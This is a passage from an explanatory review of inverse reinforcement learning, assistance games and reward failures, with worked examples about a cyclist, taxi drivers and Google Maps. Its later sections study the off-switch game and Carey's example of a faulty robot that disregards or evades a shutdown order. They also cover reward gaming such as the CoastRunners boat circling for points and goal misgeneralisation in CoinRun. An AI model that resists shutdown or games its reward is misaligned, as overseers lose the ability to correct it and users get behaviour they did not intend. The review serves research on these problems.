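$$\nabla L(\theta)=\tilde f-\sum_\zeta P(\zeta\mid\theta)f_\zeta,$$

the expert's average features $\tilde f$ minus the model's. If the expert meets fewer busy junctions than the model predicts, the weight on junctions goes down. When the gradient reaches zero, the two averages match, so Abbeel and Ng's guarantee applies.

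Suppose a cyclist has three ways to work, and we record ten rides:

| Route | Kilometres | Busy junctions | Recorded rides | Probability at first | After one update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main road | 4 | 5 | 2 | 33% | 30% |
| Canal path | 5 | 1 | 7 | 33% | 56% |
| Park loop | 8 | 0 | 1 | 33% | 14% |

Both weights start at zero, which makes the routes equally likely. The model's averages are then 5.67 kilometres and 2 junctions, while the cyclist's are 5.1 and 1.7. The gradient is

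$$(5.1-5.67,\ 1.7-2)=(-0.57,\ -0.3).$$

A step of size 1 makes these numbers the new weights. The main road now has a reward of about −3.77, the canal path −3.13 and the park loop −4.53, which gives the probabilities in the last column. The model's average distance is now 5.12 kilometres, almost the same as the cyclist's, but its average number of junctions is 2.06. The next update will therefore mostly lower the weight on junctions.

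With more updates, the probabilities approach 20%, 70% and 10%, and the weights approach −0.82 per kilometre and −0.52 per junction. In this model, the cyclist would ride about 630 metres further to avoid one busy junction. We can apply the same weights in a city where the cyclist has never been. If the choice there is between a 5-kilometre route with four junctions and a 6-kilometre route with two, the model predicts a 55% chance that the cyclist will take the longer one.

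Zero weights no longer explain the ten recorded rides as well as the final weights do, because they make those rides about 19 times less likely. Ruling out zero weights depends on the assumption that the cyclist is more likely to take better routes. If the cyclist had picked routes by habit, the method would still have produced weights that looked just as meaningful.

### Taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

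A city has too many routes to list, so Ziebart and colleagues calculate the model's average features in two passes over the road map. The first works backwards from the destination and adds up the exponentiated rewards of all the ways to get there from each road segment, which gives the probability of each turn. The second works forwards from the start and uses those probabilities to calculate how often the model's routes include each segment.

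They applied the method to 12 weeks of GPS recordings from 25 taxi drivers, covering more than 100,000 miles around Pittsburgh. The map had over 300,000 road segments. Twenty-two features described each route, such as the miles on each type of road and the number of hard left turns. After discarding short, circular or noisy trips, the researchers trained the model on a fifth of the rest and tested it on the other 7,403. They gave each method the start and destination and asked how well its preferred route matched the driver's:

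| Method | Average share of distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Choice at each junction | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

Maximum entropy did best, but its lead over the method in the third row was small. That method sets the probability of each turn at a junction by the best route that follows it, which distorts the probabilities of whole routes. Suppose three equally good routes lead to a destination, and two of them share their first road. The junction method gives 25% to each of those two and 50% to the other, while maximum entropy gives all three the same probability. Ziebart and colleagues also used their model to predict where a driver was going from the first part of a trip, since a driver whose route would be a strange way to reach the airport is less likely to be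 going there.

Road navigation is unusually easy to model because turning left reliably takes the driver left. When actions have random results, the formula above is only an approximation. A later version, maximum causal entropy, removes this limitation by letting choices depend only on what has already happened. Gleave and Toyer called it the most popular form of inverse reinforcement learning at the time in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022).

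### A classifier instead of a goal

Many of these algorithms have to solve a whole reinforcement learning problem each time they adjust the reward. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, asked why anyone should pay for this if the aim is only to act like the expert. They proved that inferring a reward by maximum causal entropy and then training a policy on it amounts to matching the expert's occupancy measure,

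$$\rho_\pi(s,a)=\pi(a\mid s)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t P(s_t=s\mid\pi),$$

which is how often, with discounting, the policy takes each action in each state. This is feature matching with a separate feature for every combination of state and action. A perfect match would therefore earn the expert's return under any reward function, with no list of features that might leave out pedestrians.

An exact match is impractical, because a limited set of recordings covers only a few of the possible combinations. Ho and Ermon instead train a classifier $D$, a network that estimates the probability that a state and action came from the learner and not from the expert. It works as follows:

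1. The learner acts, and a program records its states and actions.
2. The classifier trains to tell these from the expert's.
3. The learner takes a small reinforcement learning step to lower its cost, $\log D(s,a)$, which is low where the classifier finds its behaviour expert-like.
4. The three steps repeat.

The classifier tries to raise the following quantity, and the policy tries to lower it:

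$$\sum_{s,a}\Big(\rho_\pi(s,a)\log D(s,a)+\rho_{\pi_E}(s,a)\log\big(1-D(s,a)\big)\Big),$$

where $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy.

The researchers tested the method on nine simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole to making a humanoid run. The experts were policies trained by ordinary reinforcement learning on the true costs, so the researchers could measure how close each imitator came. On the humanoid, the method matched the expert with every amount of data they tried, while cloning never got above 60% of the expert's performance. This is probably because the learner practises and so discovers where its own mistakes lead, without needing an expert to correct them as DAgger does. Cloning needed fewer demonstrations than the method in a task where a simple robot arm reaches for a target.

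The method used a lot of practice, about as much as reinforcement learning had needed to train the experts from the true costs. In a simulator this takes computing time, but a real bicycle would fall over many times.

The method also gives up the goal. For a given learner, the best possible classifier is

$$D(s,a)=\frac{\rho_\pi(s,a)}{\rho_\pi(s,a)+\rho_{\pi_E}(s,a)}.$$

Suppose the commuter takes the canal path on 70% of rides and the main road on 20%, while the learner takes them on 30% and 60%. If we treat each route as a single action, the classifier gives 0.3 for the canal and 0.75 for the main road. The costs are −1.20 and −0.29, and the lower cost pushes the learner towards the canal. Once the learner matches the commuter, a perfectly trained classifier gives 0.5 for every route, so every route costs −0.69. This constant score explains the commuter's behaviour no better than a reward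 of zero.

Earlier in training, the scores depend on what the learner is doing wrong, so they don't represent the commuter's preferences either. For this reason, *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) does not fully classify the method as inverse reinforcement learning. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) likewise says that the learned rewards may not correspond to a true reward, although they work for matching behaviour. If the city closes the canal path, the classifier can't show how the commuter would weigh distance against junctions when choosing another route. Researchers who only want the behaviour still use the approach, and *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) builds on it for settings with several agents.

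### Google Maps

A navigation service needs the goal itself, because people ask for routes between any two places. A policy would have to specify the right turn at every segment for every possible destination, while a reward function needs only one set of road segment scores for all destinations. Google can calculate these scores in advance, store them, and use a fast search to find the best route for each request.

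*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* describes how a Google team applied inverse reinforcement learning to a road network with about 200 million states. The training data contained 110 million routes, and the largest reward model had 360 million adjustable numbers, including one for every road segment. The team divided the world into regions, trained a separate reward model for each, and used 1.4 years of processor time in total. As far as the team knew, this was the largest published study of the method in a real-world setting.

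Their algorithm combines earlier ones. It considers all possible routes for the first few steps, as in maximum entropy, and then assumes the best route, which takes much less computation. When the first stage lasted ten steps, the algorithm gave the most accurate routes and trained 70% faster than maximum entropy. The team suggest that people may plan similarly, thinking carefully about nearby choices and guessing roughly beyond them. The accuracy figures are consistent with this but don't test it directly.

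The team counted a route as correct only if it matched the traveller's route exactly. With Google's hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads, 42.8% of driving routes worldwide were correct. The team's inverse reinforcement learning method raised this to 49.6%, a relative gain of 15.9%. For mopeds and other two-wheelers, which the team could test only in selected cities, the relative gain was 24.1%. Compared with the next-best inverse reinforcement learning method, the gains were just 0.4% for driving and 0.2% for two-wheelers.

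Most of the improvement came from richer reward models. In the nine test cities, maximum entropy with a simple linear reward got 45.2% of driving routes right. With the largest reward model it got 50.1%, and the new algorithm with the same model got 50.3%.

The learned rewards carried over to new destinations, but accuracy dropped when the team used one region's reward model in another, which they attribute to local preferences. Some of the learned rewards didn't reflect preferences. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because it had a gate, which never closed. Drivers used the road anyway, so the model learned a large bonus for that segment that cancelled the mistaken penalty. The bonus improved the routes, but anyone who read it as a preference would wrongly conclude that drivers especially liked that road.

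## What behaviour cannot reveal about human goals, from 2016

The false bonus in Nottingham came from a mistake in the map rather than a shortage of data. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) separates two obstacles to inferring goals. The first is partial identifiability, which means that many reward functions can fit the same behaviour. The second is misspecification, which means that the behavioural model is wrong about how people's goals lead to their actions. More data can help a lot with the first problem, but if the behavioural model is wrong, more data may only make an algorithm more confident of the wrong goal.

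### Better experiments

We could measure how strongly the rider prefers the bakery to the park by finding how much further away the bakery must be before the rider chooses the park instead. If each trial halves the range of possible distances, ten trials narrow about a kilometre down to a metre. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) proves a much more general result. A learner that can choose how actions lead from state to state can recover the reward function as fully as is theoretically possible with only a logarithmic number of experiments.

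Existing differences between situations can also help when researchers can't change the environment themselves. For people who choose noisily, as in the maximum-entropy method, *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* proves that demonstrations from two sufficiently different environments, or with two different discount factors, can be enough to recover the reward function up to an added constant. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an easy test of whether several experts' demonstrations are enough to do this. It also shows that a machine can sometimes learn the best policy for a new environment even when those demonstrations aren't enough to recover the reward function.

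All these results assume that we already know how the experts' actions follow from their rewards.

### Goals and planners

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and biases. We observe only the policy, $\pi=p(R)$, and have to infer both $R$ and $p$ from it.

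Suppose a cyclist stops at a bakery every morning and buys a pastry. Here are four explanations:

| Planner | How it chooses | Reward for a pastry |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | Takes the best action | +1 |
| Anti-rational | Takes the worst action | −1 |
| Indifferent | Stops for a pastry whatever the rewards are | 0 |
| Easily tempted | Takes the best action, except near a bakery | −1 |

A machine that wanted to help would buy the cyclist pastries under the first explanation and suggest another route under the fourth. Further observation could separate these two, because a cyclist who regrets the pastries might choose a street without a bakery. But it could never separate the first from the second. If $-p$ is the planner that treats every reward as its negative, then

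$$(-p)(-R)=p(R).$$

The two pairs therefore make the same prediction in every situation. The easily tempted planner also has such a mirror image. No amount of data can rule out the indifferent planner either, because we can define it as doing whatever the cyclist is observed to do. Armstrong and Mindermann even assume that the machine is given the person's exact policy, so further observation would add nothing.

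This ignorance could lead to large losses. Suppose a machine has to choose between two routes, each worth somewhere between −1 and 1 to the person. Whichever it picks, the person could end up 2 points worse off than with the other. Tossing a coin reduces the worst average loss to 1, and no other way of choosing does better. Armstrong and Mindermann use a general version of this result, by Tom Everitt and colleagues: whatever policy the machine follows, some reward function makes its loss at least half of the largest loss that any policy could cause.

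Scientists usually choose between explanations that fit equally well by preferring the simplest, a principle called Occam's razor. One way to measure complexity is by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't help here:

1. Any pair that fits the behaviour also gives us the policy, by applying the planner to the reward function. So no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
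2. A program for the policy needs only a short addition to become an indifferent planner with a reward of zero. This pair is therefore close to the simplest possible.
3. Turning $(p,R)$ into $(-p,-R)$ takes only two minus signs, so the true goal and its opposite are about equally simple.
4. A realistic pair has to describe human biases in detail, so it is probably more complex than the indifferent one.

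The paper cites an example of such a detail from an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A realistic planner would have to account for the size of this effect and for why it seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. This fourth step is a conjecture. The other steps depend on a reasonable choice of programming language, since one could invent a language in which the true pair is a single character.

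Occam's razor still works well in physics, even though we could also put minus signs into a physical law so that they cancel out. A physicist who only wants predictions loses nothing by using that version. But a machine that is going to maximise $R$ needs the right sign, even though both versions predict the person equally well. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* makes this distinction between predicting people and working out what they want.

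People often agree when they judge each other's goals. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that don't come from observing behaviour, which they call normative assumptions. For example, we might assume that someone who regrets buying a pastry is usually right to regret it. The behavioural model therefore has to come from somewhere other than the behaviour, so it could be wrong. Goal inference isn't hopeless, though, because no engineer would suppose that the cyclist always does the worst possible thing.

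### How wrong the model can be

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors the three most common behavioural models can tolerate. The first model assumes that people act optimally. The second, Boltzmann rationality, assumes that they choose each action with a probability that grows with its value:

$$P(a\mid s)\propto e^{\beta Q^*(s,a)}.$$

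$Q^*(s,a)$ is the action's optimal Q-value, and a larger $\beta$ means less randomness. The third model, maximum causal entropy, assumes that people maximise their reward plus a bonus for keeping their choices random.

The inferred reward function can match the true one by having the same optimal policies or, more strictly, by ranking all policies in the same order.

| Model | Errors that leave the optimal policies right | Errors that leave the whole ranking right |
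|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if people sometimes take every action and take the best ones most often | Only a wrong level of randomness |
| Maximum causal entropy | Some, but with no simple description | Only a wrong level of randomness |

Suppose a commuter takes the canal path on half of all days, the main road on a quarter and the park loop on a quarter. Fitting the Boltzmann model with $\beta=1$ gives the canal path a value $\ln 2\approx0.69$ points higher than either alternative. This ranks the right route first if the canal path is the commuter's favourite, but it also rates the other two as equally good. If the commuter much prefers the main road to the park loop and chooses between them by habit, the model gives no reason to recommend one over the other when the canal path closes.

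None of the three models can tolerate a wrong discount factor or a wrong account of where actions lead. The reason for the first is that potential-based shaping leaves behaviour unchanged only for the discount factor it was built for. Suppose an algorithm assumes a discount factor of 0.99. It can't rule out a reward function with an extra potential of 1,000 at a fountain, because the extra terms cancel. If a machine then uses this reward function with a discount factor of 0.9, what remains is worth

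$$(0.99-0.9)\times 1000=90$$

points for every step at the fountain. Unless the other rewards are large, the machine will ride there and stay.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, show that a nearly correct discount factor doesn't guarantee a nearly correct ranking of policies, contrary to what they supposed in 2023. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where both rank all policies identically, to 1, where they rank them in opposite orders. However small the error in the discount factor, the distance isn't guaranteed to be below 0.5 under these models. The same is true of errors in the assumed effects of actions. In the fountain example, an error of 0.001 in the discount factor is just as bad if the potential is 90,000.

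They also prove that a tiny change in behaviour can reverse the inferred ranking. If a commuter values the canal path 0.01 points above the main road, the Boltzmann model predicts that the commuter will take it on 50.25% of rides. If the commuter prefers the main road by the same amount, the figure is 49.75%. A small bias could easily shift one figure to the other. The distance ignores the size of the rewards, so it treats this as a complete reversal, although the commuter would hardly mind taking the less preferred route.

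Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a medical database may lack something the doctor could see at the time. A good treatment decision then looks poor, and an algorithm may infer the wrong goal to explain it. Limited attention causes a similar problem. If a driver overlooks a patch of ice between two traffic cones, an algorithm that assumes full attention must find another reason for driving over it. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) compares a model of such inattention with a form of inverse reinforcement learning that can explain the behaviour by adding a reward for driving on ice.

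### Evidence that small errors are often harmless

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) are more optimistic in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They prove that, in tasks with continuous actions, a hypothetical person can behave almost exactly as the model assumes and still have their reward inferred badly wrong. But the proof changes the person's behaviour only at the exact actions in the recordings. Real people are unlikely to have a bias this specific, which might affect a handlebar angle of 3.217 degrees but not 3.218.

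They then prove that the error is limited under certain conditions. If $\theta^*$ contains the true reward parameters and $\tilde\theta$ the inferred ones, then on average over possible demonstrations,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2\le\frac{2}{c}\,\mathbb{E}_s\big[D_{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\tilde\pi)\big].$$

The right-hand side measures how far the person's policy $\pi^*$ differs from the model $\tilde\pi$ in the situations the person visits. Halving this difference halves the bound. The main condition, strong log-concavity, requires the logarithm of each action's probability to curve downwards with a curvature of at least $c$ as the reward parameters change. The best-fitting reward then sits at a clear peak, and a small change in behaviour can't move it far. Hong and colleagues found that many natural biases satisfy this condition, but they also give a simple navigation problem that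 violates it.

They tested the idea on three small grids with a goal, some lava, and a nearer stopping place worth 1 point. The algorithm had to infer how much the goal was worth. Moves went in the wrong direction 30% of the time, but some simulated people underestimated this risk, and others cared too little about later rewards. In both cases, small differences from the assumed model led to small errors in the inferred reward. The results were similar in a spacecraft landing game, where the algorithm had to infer the position of the landing pad and the simulated people misjudged the engine's power or were still learning to fly.

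Ten people then played the landing game. They often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before reaching a pad that was off to one side. The researchers cloned a policy from all the players' flights and gave the algorithm a series of behavioural models, ranging from a near-optimal pilot to the cloned policy. The algorithm inferred the pad's position more accurately as the model behaved more like the players.

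This test was easier than most real problems. The algorithm had to infer only one number, and each new model was closer to the correct one. Researchers who study human biases usually don't know which changes will bring their models closer to the correct one.

The two pairs of results can both be true because they rest on different assumptions:

| | Skalse and Abate (2024) | Hong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
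| Possible rewards | Almost any reward function, and many may fit | Exactly one best fit |
| Possible people | Anyone close enough to the model | People whose behaviour is strongly log-concave |
| Measure of error | Difference in how the rewards rank policies | Distance between reward parameters |
| Guarantee | Must hold in the worst case | Holds on average over demonstrations |

Skalse and Abate object to this measure of error because multiplying all rewards by ten creates a large distance without changing any decision, while two sets of tiny rewards with opposite signs are very close but lead to opposite behaviour. They also note that real problems rarely have just one best-fitting reward. They accept that their own negative results might disappear if designers can rule out strange reward functions, such as the one with the fountain, without ruling out the true one.

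*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) falls between the two positions. It considers an expert who is slightly mistaken about the objective. If a single reward function close to the true one explains the expert's behaviour in every environment, the inferred reward works in new environments about as well as the expert does. The theory doesn't cover experts who always take the same action in the same state. It may not cover short-sighted people either, since different environments may require different reward functions to explain what they do.

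### A machine that is unsure of the goal

In the methods so far, the machine observes a person. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead proposes a game in which a human and a robot both act and receive the same reward. Only the human knows the reward parameters $\theta$. The robot starts with a probability for each possible $\theta$ and updates these probabilities as the human acts. If the robot sees someone make coffee every morning, it should learn to bring that person coffee, not to want coffee for itself.

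The human has a reason to teach because both players benefit if the robot learns. In one example, the human first makes two office supplies, and the robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple $1-\theta$, where $\theta$ can be anything from 0 to 1.

Suppose $\theta=0.48$. A human who ignored the robot would make two staples, worth 1.04 in total. The robot would infer only that staples are worth more and make 90 of them, worth 46.8. If the human instead makes one of each, the total is only 1.00, but the robot can infer that the two are about equally valuable. It then makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human's output is worth 0.04 less than before, and the robot's is worth 3.2 more.

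Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect people to depart from expert behaviour when they know a machine is learning from them. An algorithm that treats every demonstration as an efficient attempt at the task would then have the wrong model of their behaviour. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) identifies another limit on passive observation. Suppose someone who wants tea has to boil water, while someone who wants any hot drink is equally likely to boil water or warm milk. If a robot initially considers the two goals equally likely and sees the person boil water, the probability that they specifically want tea rises only to two thirds, even if they are perfectly rational.

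Solving the game is hard because the robot has to plan for every possible $\theta$. The first paper reduced it to a single-agent problem with a hidden state. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) made the calculation exponentially easier and removed the requirement that the human be rational.

### The off-switch game

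In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, the robot has a plan and three choices. It can carry out the plan at once, switch itself off, or propose the plan and let the human decide. Suppose the plan is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4, and only the human knows which. Carrying it out is worth

$$0.6\times10-0.4\times20=-2.$$

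Switching off is worth 0. If the robot proposes the plan, a rational human allows it when it is good and vetoes it when it is bad, so proposing is worth $0.6\times10+0.4\times0=6$. The robot therefore does best by leaving its off switch working. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this is true whenever the human is rational and the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad.

Real people make mistakes. If the human makes the wrong decision with probability $e$ and the plan is good with probability $q$, proposing it is worth

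$$10q(1-e)-20(1-q)e.$$

| Probability that the plan is good | Value of acting at once | Value of asking a perfect judge | Error rate above which asking is no longer best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 6 | 43% |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |

As the robot becomes more confident, it has less reason to tolerate human error. This can be right, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that shouldn't let the toddler it is taking to preschool switch it off. But a robot that is confident and wrong would also ignore the human.

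Designers can't avoid this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then be much less useful. The human is also the robot's only source of information in the game. If the robot could learn about the plan in another way, it might disable the switch, find out more, and then decide for itself. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and shows that five statistics determine what the robot does.

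### When the robot's beliefs are wrong

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) objects that people need an off switch most when the programmers have made a mistake, and that the same mistake can remove the robot's reason to obey the switch. In Carey's example, the robot chooses between a safe plan worth 1 point and a risky plan worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. The human knows which value is correct, but in 10% of cases a sign error makes the robot count the −50 as +54.

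The faulty robot always prefers the risky plan, because it believes the plan is worth either 2 or 54 points and the alternative is worth 1. In 5% of all cases the plan loses 50 points, which lowers the average by 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2 points, so the human loses points on average. Adding an off switch doesn't help if the robot treats the order to shut down only as evidence about the plan. The robot is uncertain what the plan is worth, but it doesn't consider the true possibility, and under every possibility it does consider, the plan is worth at least 2 points, while shutting down is worth 0.

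If the programmers instead force the robot to obey the order, the human can expect 0.9 points, getting 1 point from the 90% of robots that work and 0 from the rest. But this also fails if a faulty robot can avoid the place where the human can give the order. Giving the robot a large reward for shutting down would make the working robots shut down too. Carey argues for a small, separate shutdown module that engineers can check thoroughly, in a system with no incentive to remove it. It would not depend on every other part of the robot being right.

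### Building houses in Minecraft

For years, researchers studied these games, now usually called assistance games, only in small worlds with fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, created a game with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. A person builds a house in a version of the computer game Minecraft, on a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 blocks. The assistant can also place and break blocks, but it can't see the plan for the house. Each correct change earns both players 1 point, and each wrong one loses them 1 point.

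An assistant trained with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned to do almost nothing. Early in training, most of its guesses were wrong and lost points, and the person's actions also affected the score, which obscured the assistant's contribution. Laidlaw and colleagues tried rewarding the assistant only for blocks it placed itself. This helped slightly, but they warn that such an assistant could have a reason to stop the person from building so that it can place the blocks instead.

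The AssistanceZero algorithm separates predicting the person's goal from choosing an action. A neural network predicts which type of block belongs in each position and what the person will do next. A search program uses these predictions to compare possible actions. When the assistant helped a simulated person build houses not used in training, it built 27% of the house and reduced the person's actions from 200 to 158.

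The assistant also needed a realistic model of human behaviour to train with. The researchers recorded five people building houses over 18 sessions and compared eight models. Models trained only to maximise the reward predicted human actions badly and built much too fast. Models trained to imitate people predicted their actions well but built too slowly, apparently because their mistakes compounded. After 20 minutes, the best imitation model had finished 71% of the house, while people had finished 95%. A model that used imitation to guide a search for rewarding actions reached 91% and still predicted people well, so the researchers trained the final assistant with it.

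They then asked people to build the same house alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and with an expert human. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1, the imitator's at 1.7 and the expert's at 4.0. They needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. If AssistanceZero built a wall too high and the person broke one or two of the extra blocks, it often removed the rest.

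This is good evidence that a machine can plan usefully while unsure of a complicated goal, and that a behavioural model based on a few recordings can be good enough to help real people. But all the participants wanted a house that matched a fixed plan, and the scoring rule was correct, so the experiment didn't test what happens after a mistake like Carey's. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) extends assistance games to language-model assistants that can ask users what they mean. To make the test more realistic, the paper gives the assistant a model of the user that differs from the simulated user the assistant has to help.

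## Experiments in which agents learned the wrong goal, from 2016

In *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), OpenAI describes training an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Human players try to finish the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the course and doesn't directly reward progress around it. The agent found a lagoon with three targets and turned in a large circle, timing its laps to hit each target just as it reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet its average score was 20% higher than that of human players.

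The specified objective was at fault because circling earned more points than any normal run of the course could. OpenAI had assumed the score reflected the aim of finishing the race. DeepMind (2020) treats the targets as a shaping reward that, like the progress rewards for the simulated bicycle in 1998, changed the best policy because it wasn't potential-based.

### The arm that flipped a brick

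In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot arm to pick up one Lego brick and stack it on another. Each attempt lasted 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds. With a reward only for stacked bricks, the arm learned nothing, because random movements almost never stack them. The researchers therefore added shaping rewards. In their basic version, the arm earned 0.125 points per step for having its fingers at the brick, 0.25 for holding the brick at least 3 centimetres above the table, and 1 for a finished stack.

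Some of their attempts at shaping went wrong. In one, the arm flipped the brick over, because the program calculated the grasping reward from the wrong reference point on the brick. (A point on the underside, for example, rises when the brick turns over, even if the brick never leaves the table.)

In another, the arm held the brick instead of stacking it, because it would have lost the grasping reward before getting the stacking reward. Suppose 100 steps remain and holding the brick for all of them earns 25 points. If a stacking attempt takes 10 unrewarded steps and succeeds with probability $p$, it earns $90p$ on average, so it is worth trying only if $p$ is above 28%. Early in training, $p$ is probably lower. In both cases, the specified objective was at fault.

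Popov and colleagues also got the arm to learn without shaping, using only the single reward for stacking. They started each attempt at a random point along a successful run, so the arm sometimes began with the task nearly finished.

### Copying the brake light

OpenAI suggested learning from demonstrations as one way to avoid faulty rewards, since nearly all human players would try to finish the race. But a demonstration shows what a driver did, not why. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this problem with two networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. One sees only the road, while the other also sees the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The second network has more information but drives worse, because it learns to brake when the light is on.

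Ordinary testing would miss this. Suppose the driver brakes five times a minute for two seconds each time, and the network makes ten decisions a second. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong only on the first decision of each braking and the first decision after it. That is 10 of the 600 decisions in a minute, so the rule agrees with the driver 98.3% of the time. But when the network drives, the light stays off until the network brakes, so the network never starts braking.

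De Haan and colleagues used the brake light only as an illustration. They ran their experiments in two simulated control tasks and three Atari games. Some imitators received the expert's previous action as an extra input, shown in the Atari games as a small number in the corner of the screen. Others had the same network design and demonstrations but not the extra input. Both groups predicted the expert's actions almost perfectly on recordings kept back for testing. When they acted for themselves, the imitators with the extra input needed many more demonstrations to match the others, or never did. In Pong, the imitator with the extra input predicted the expert better but played worse.

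Similar evidence comes from a realistic driving game. de Haan and colleagues reproduce figures from Wang and colleagues, who trained one network with a record of the car's recent path and one without. The network with the record predicted the driver better, but it drove about half as far and averaged 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4 for the other network. The collision counts varied widely, however.

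The fault here was mostly in what the networks learned. "Agree with the expert" was a reasonable rule, because an expert judging an imitator's own driving would often disagree with its actions. The recordings contained too few moments when the light and the road called for different actions. Braking at a light can hardly be called a goal, though, so this isn't a clear case of goal misgeneralisation.

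The proposed remedy is to find out which inputs cause the expert's actions. With $n$ inputs there are $2^n$ possible sets of causes, or about a billion for 30 inputs. The method trains a single network while blanking out random sets of inputs, so the network can act on any set. It then tries different sets in the environment and uses the total reward from each run to estimate which inputs help. In the two control tasks, this identified the right inputs within tens of runs. Ho and Ermon's classifier-based method needed about 1,500 runs to do as well in one of those tasks.

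A second version asks the expert what to do in states where different sets of inputs lead to different actions. It needed far fewer answers than DAgger in the control tasks but didn't work in the Atari games. Both versions need inputs that separate causes from distractions, so camera images require an extra network to extract them.

Nobody has found a general solution since. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists later examples, including cars that stay stopped because stopped cars in the recordings usually stayed stopped, and robots that respond to the camera's viewpoint and ignore their instructions. Each has needed its own fix or expensive expert help during training. Researchers also disagree about the cause, and some blame the distribution shift that a policy's own actions create.

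### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation. One used CoinRun, a game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Only the coin earns points. A program generates the levels, so they differ widely, but during training the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent usually ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level.

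The reward was correct, because a run that misses the coin scores zero. The agent failed because it had learned the wrong objective, like the bread-carrying machine that followed the green cycle lane.

*CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment and shows why the raw success rate can mislead. The trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, but a scripted player that just kept moving and jumping to the right got it in 55.50%, because the coin is often in its path. The trained agent may have done better only because it was more skilled at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the trained agent jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely while the coin was in view behind it.

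An agent that heads for the right-hand wall and one that just runs right behave the same way in ordinary levels. To tell them apart, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, and the agent ran through it in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. The training algorithm had two parts, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates the value of each situation. The critic gave the highest values to positions next to the wall, and its estimates did not noticeably change when the coin was present. The actor and the critic had therefore learned different wrong things from the same correct reward, so describing the system as having a single goal is too simple.

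More varied training helped, but the amount of variety needed depended on the task. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels made a large difference. In a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese in the top right corner, the agent learned to go to the corner. It kept relying on location until the researchers varied the cheese's position over quite a large area.

In a third experiment, which had no fixed location to learn, the agent earned points only for opening chests. Each chest used up a key, and during training there were twice as many chests as keys. When keys were plentiful instead, the agent went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless.

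To separate a wrong goal from plain incompetence, the researchers compare two explanations of a path $\tau$. One averages over agents pursuing various rewards, and the other averages over "devices" that follow fixed rules without a goal. They call a failure goal misgeneralisation if the reward is low and, on average,

$$p_{\text{agent}}(\tau)>p_{\text{device}}(\tau).$$

On a small grid, a path to the goal's old location was millions of times more probable under the agent explanation than under the device explanation. The device explanation fitted better when a policy got lost because its starting point had moved. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) also points out that the definition doesn't specify what counts as low reward.

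### Following a partner the wrong way

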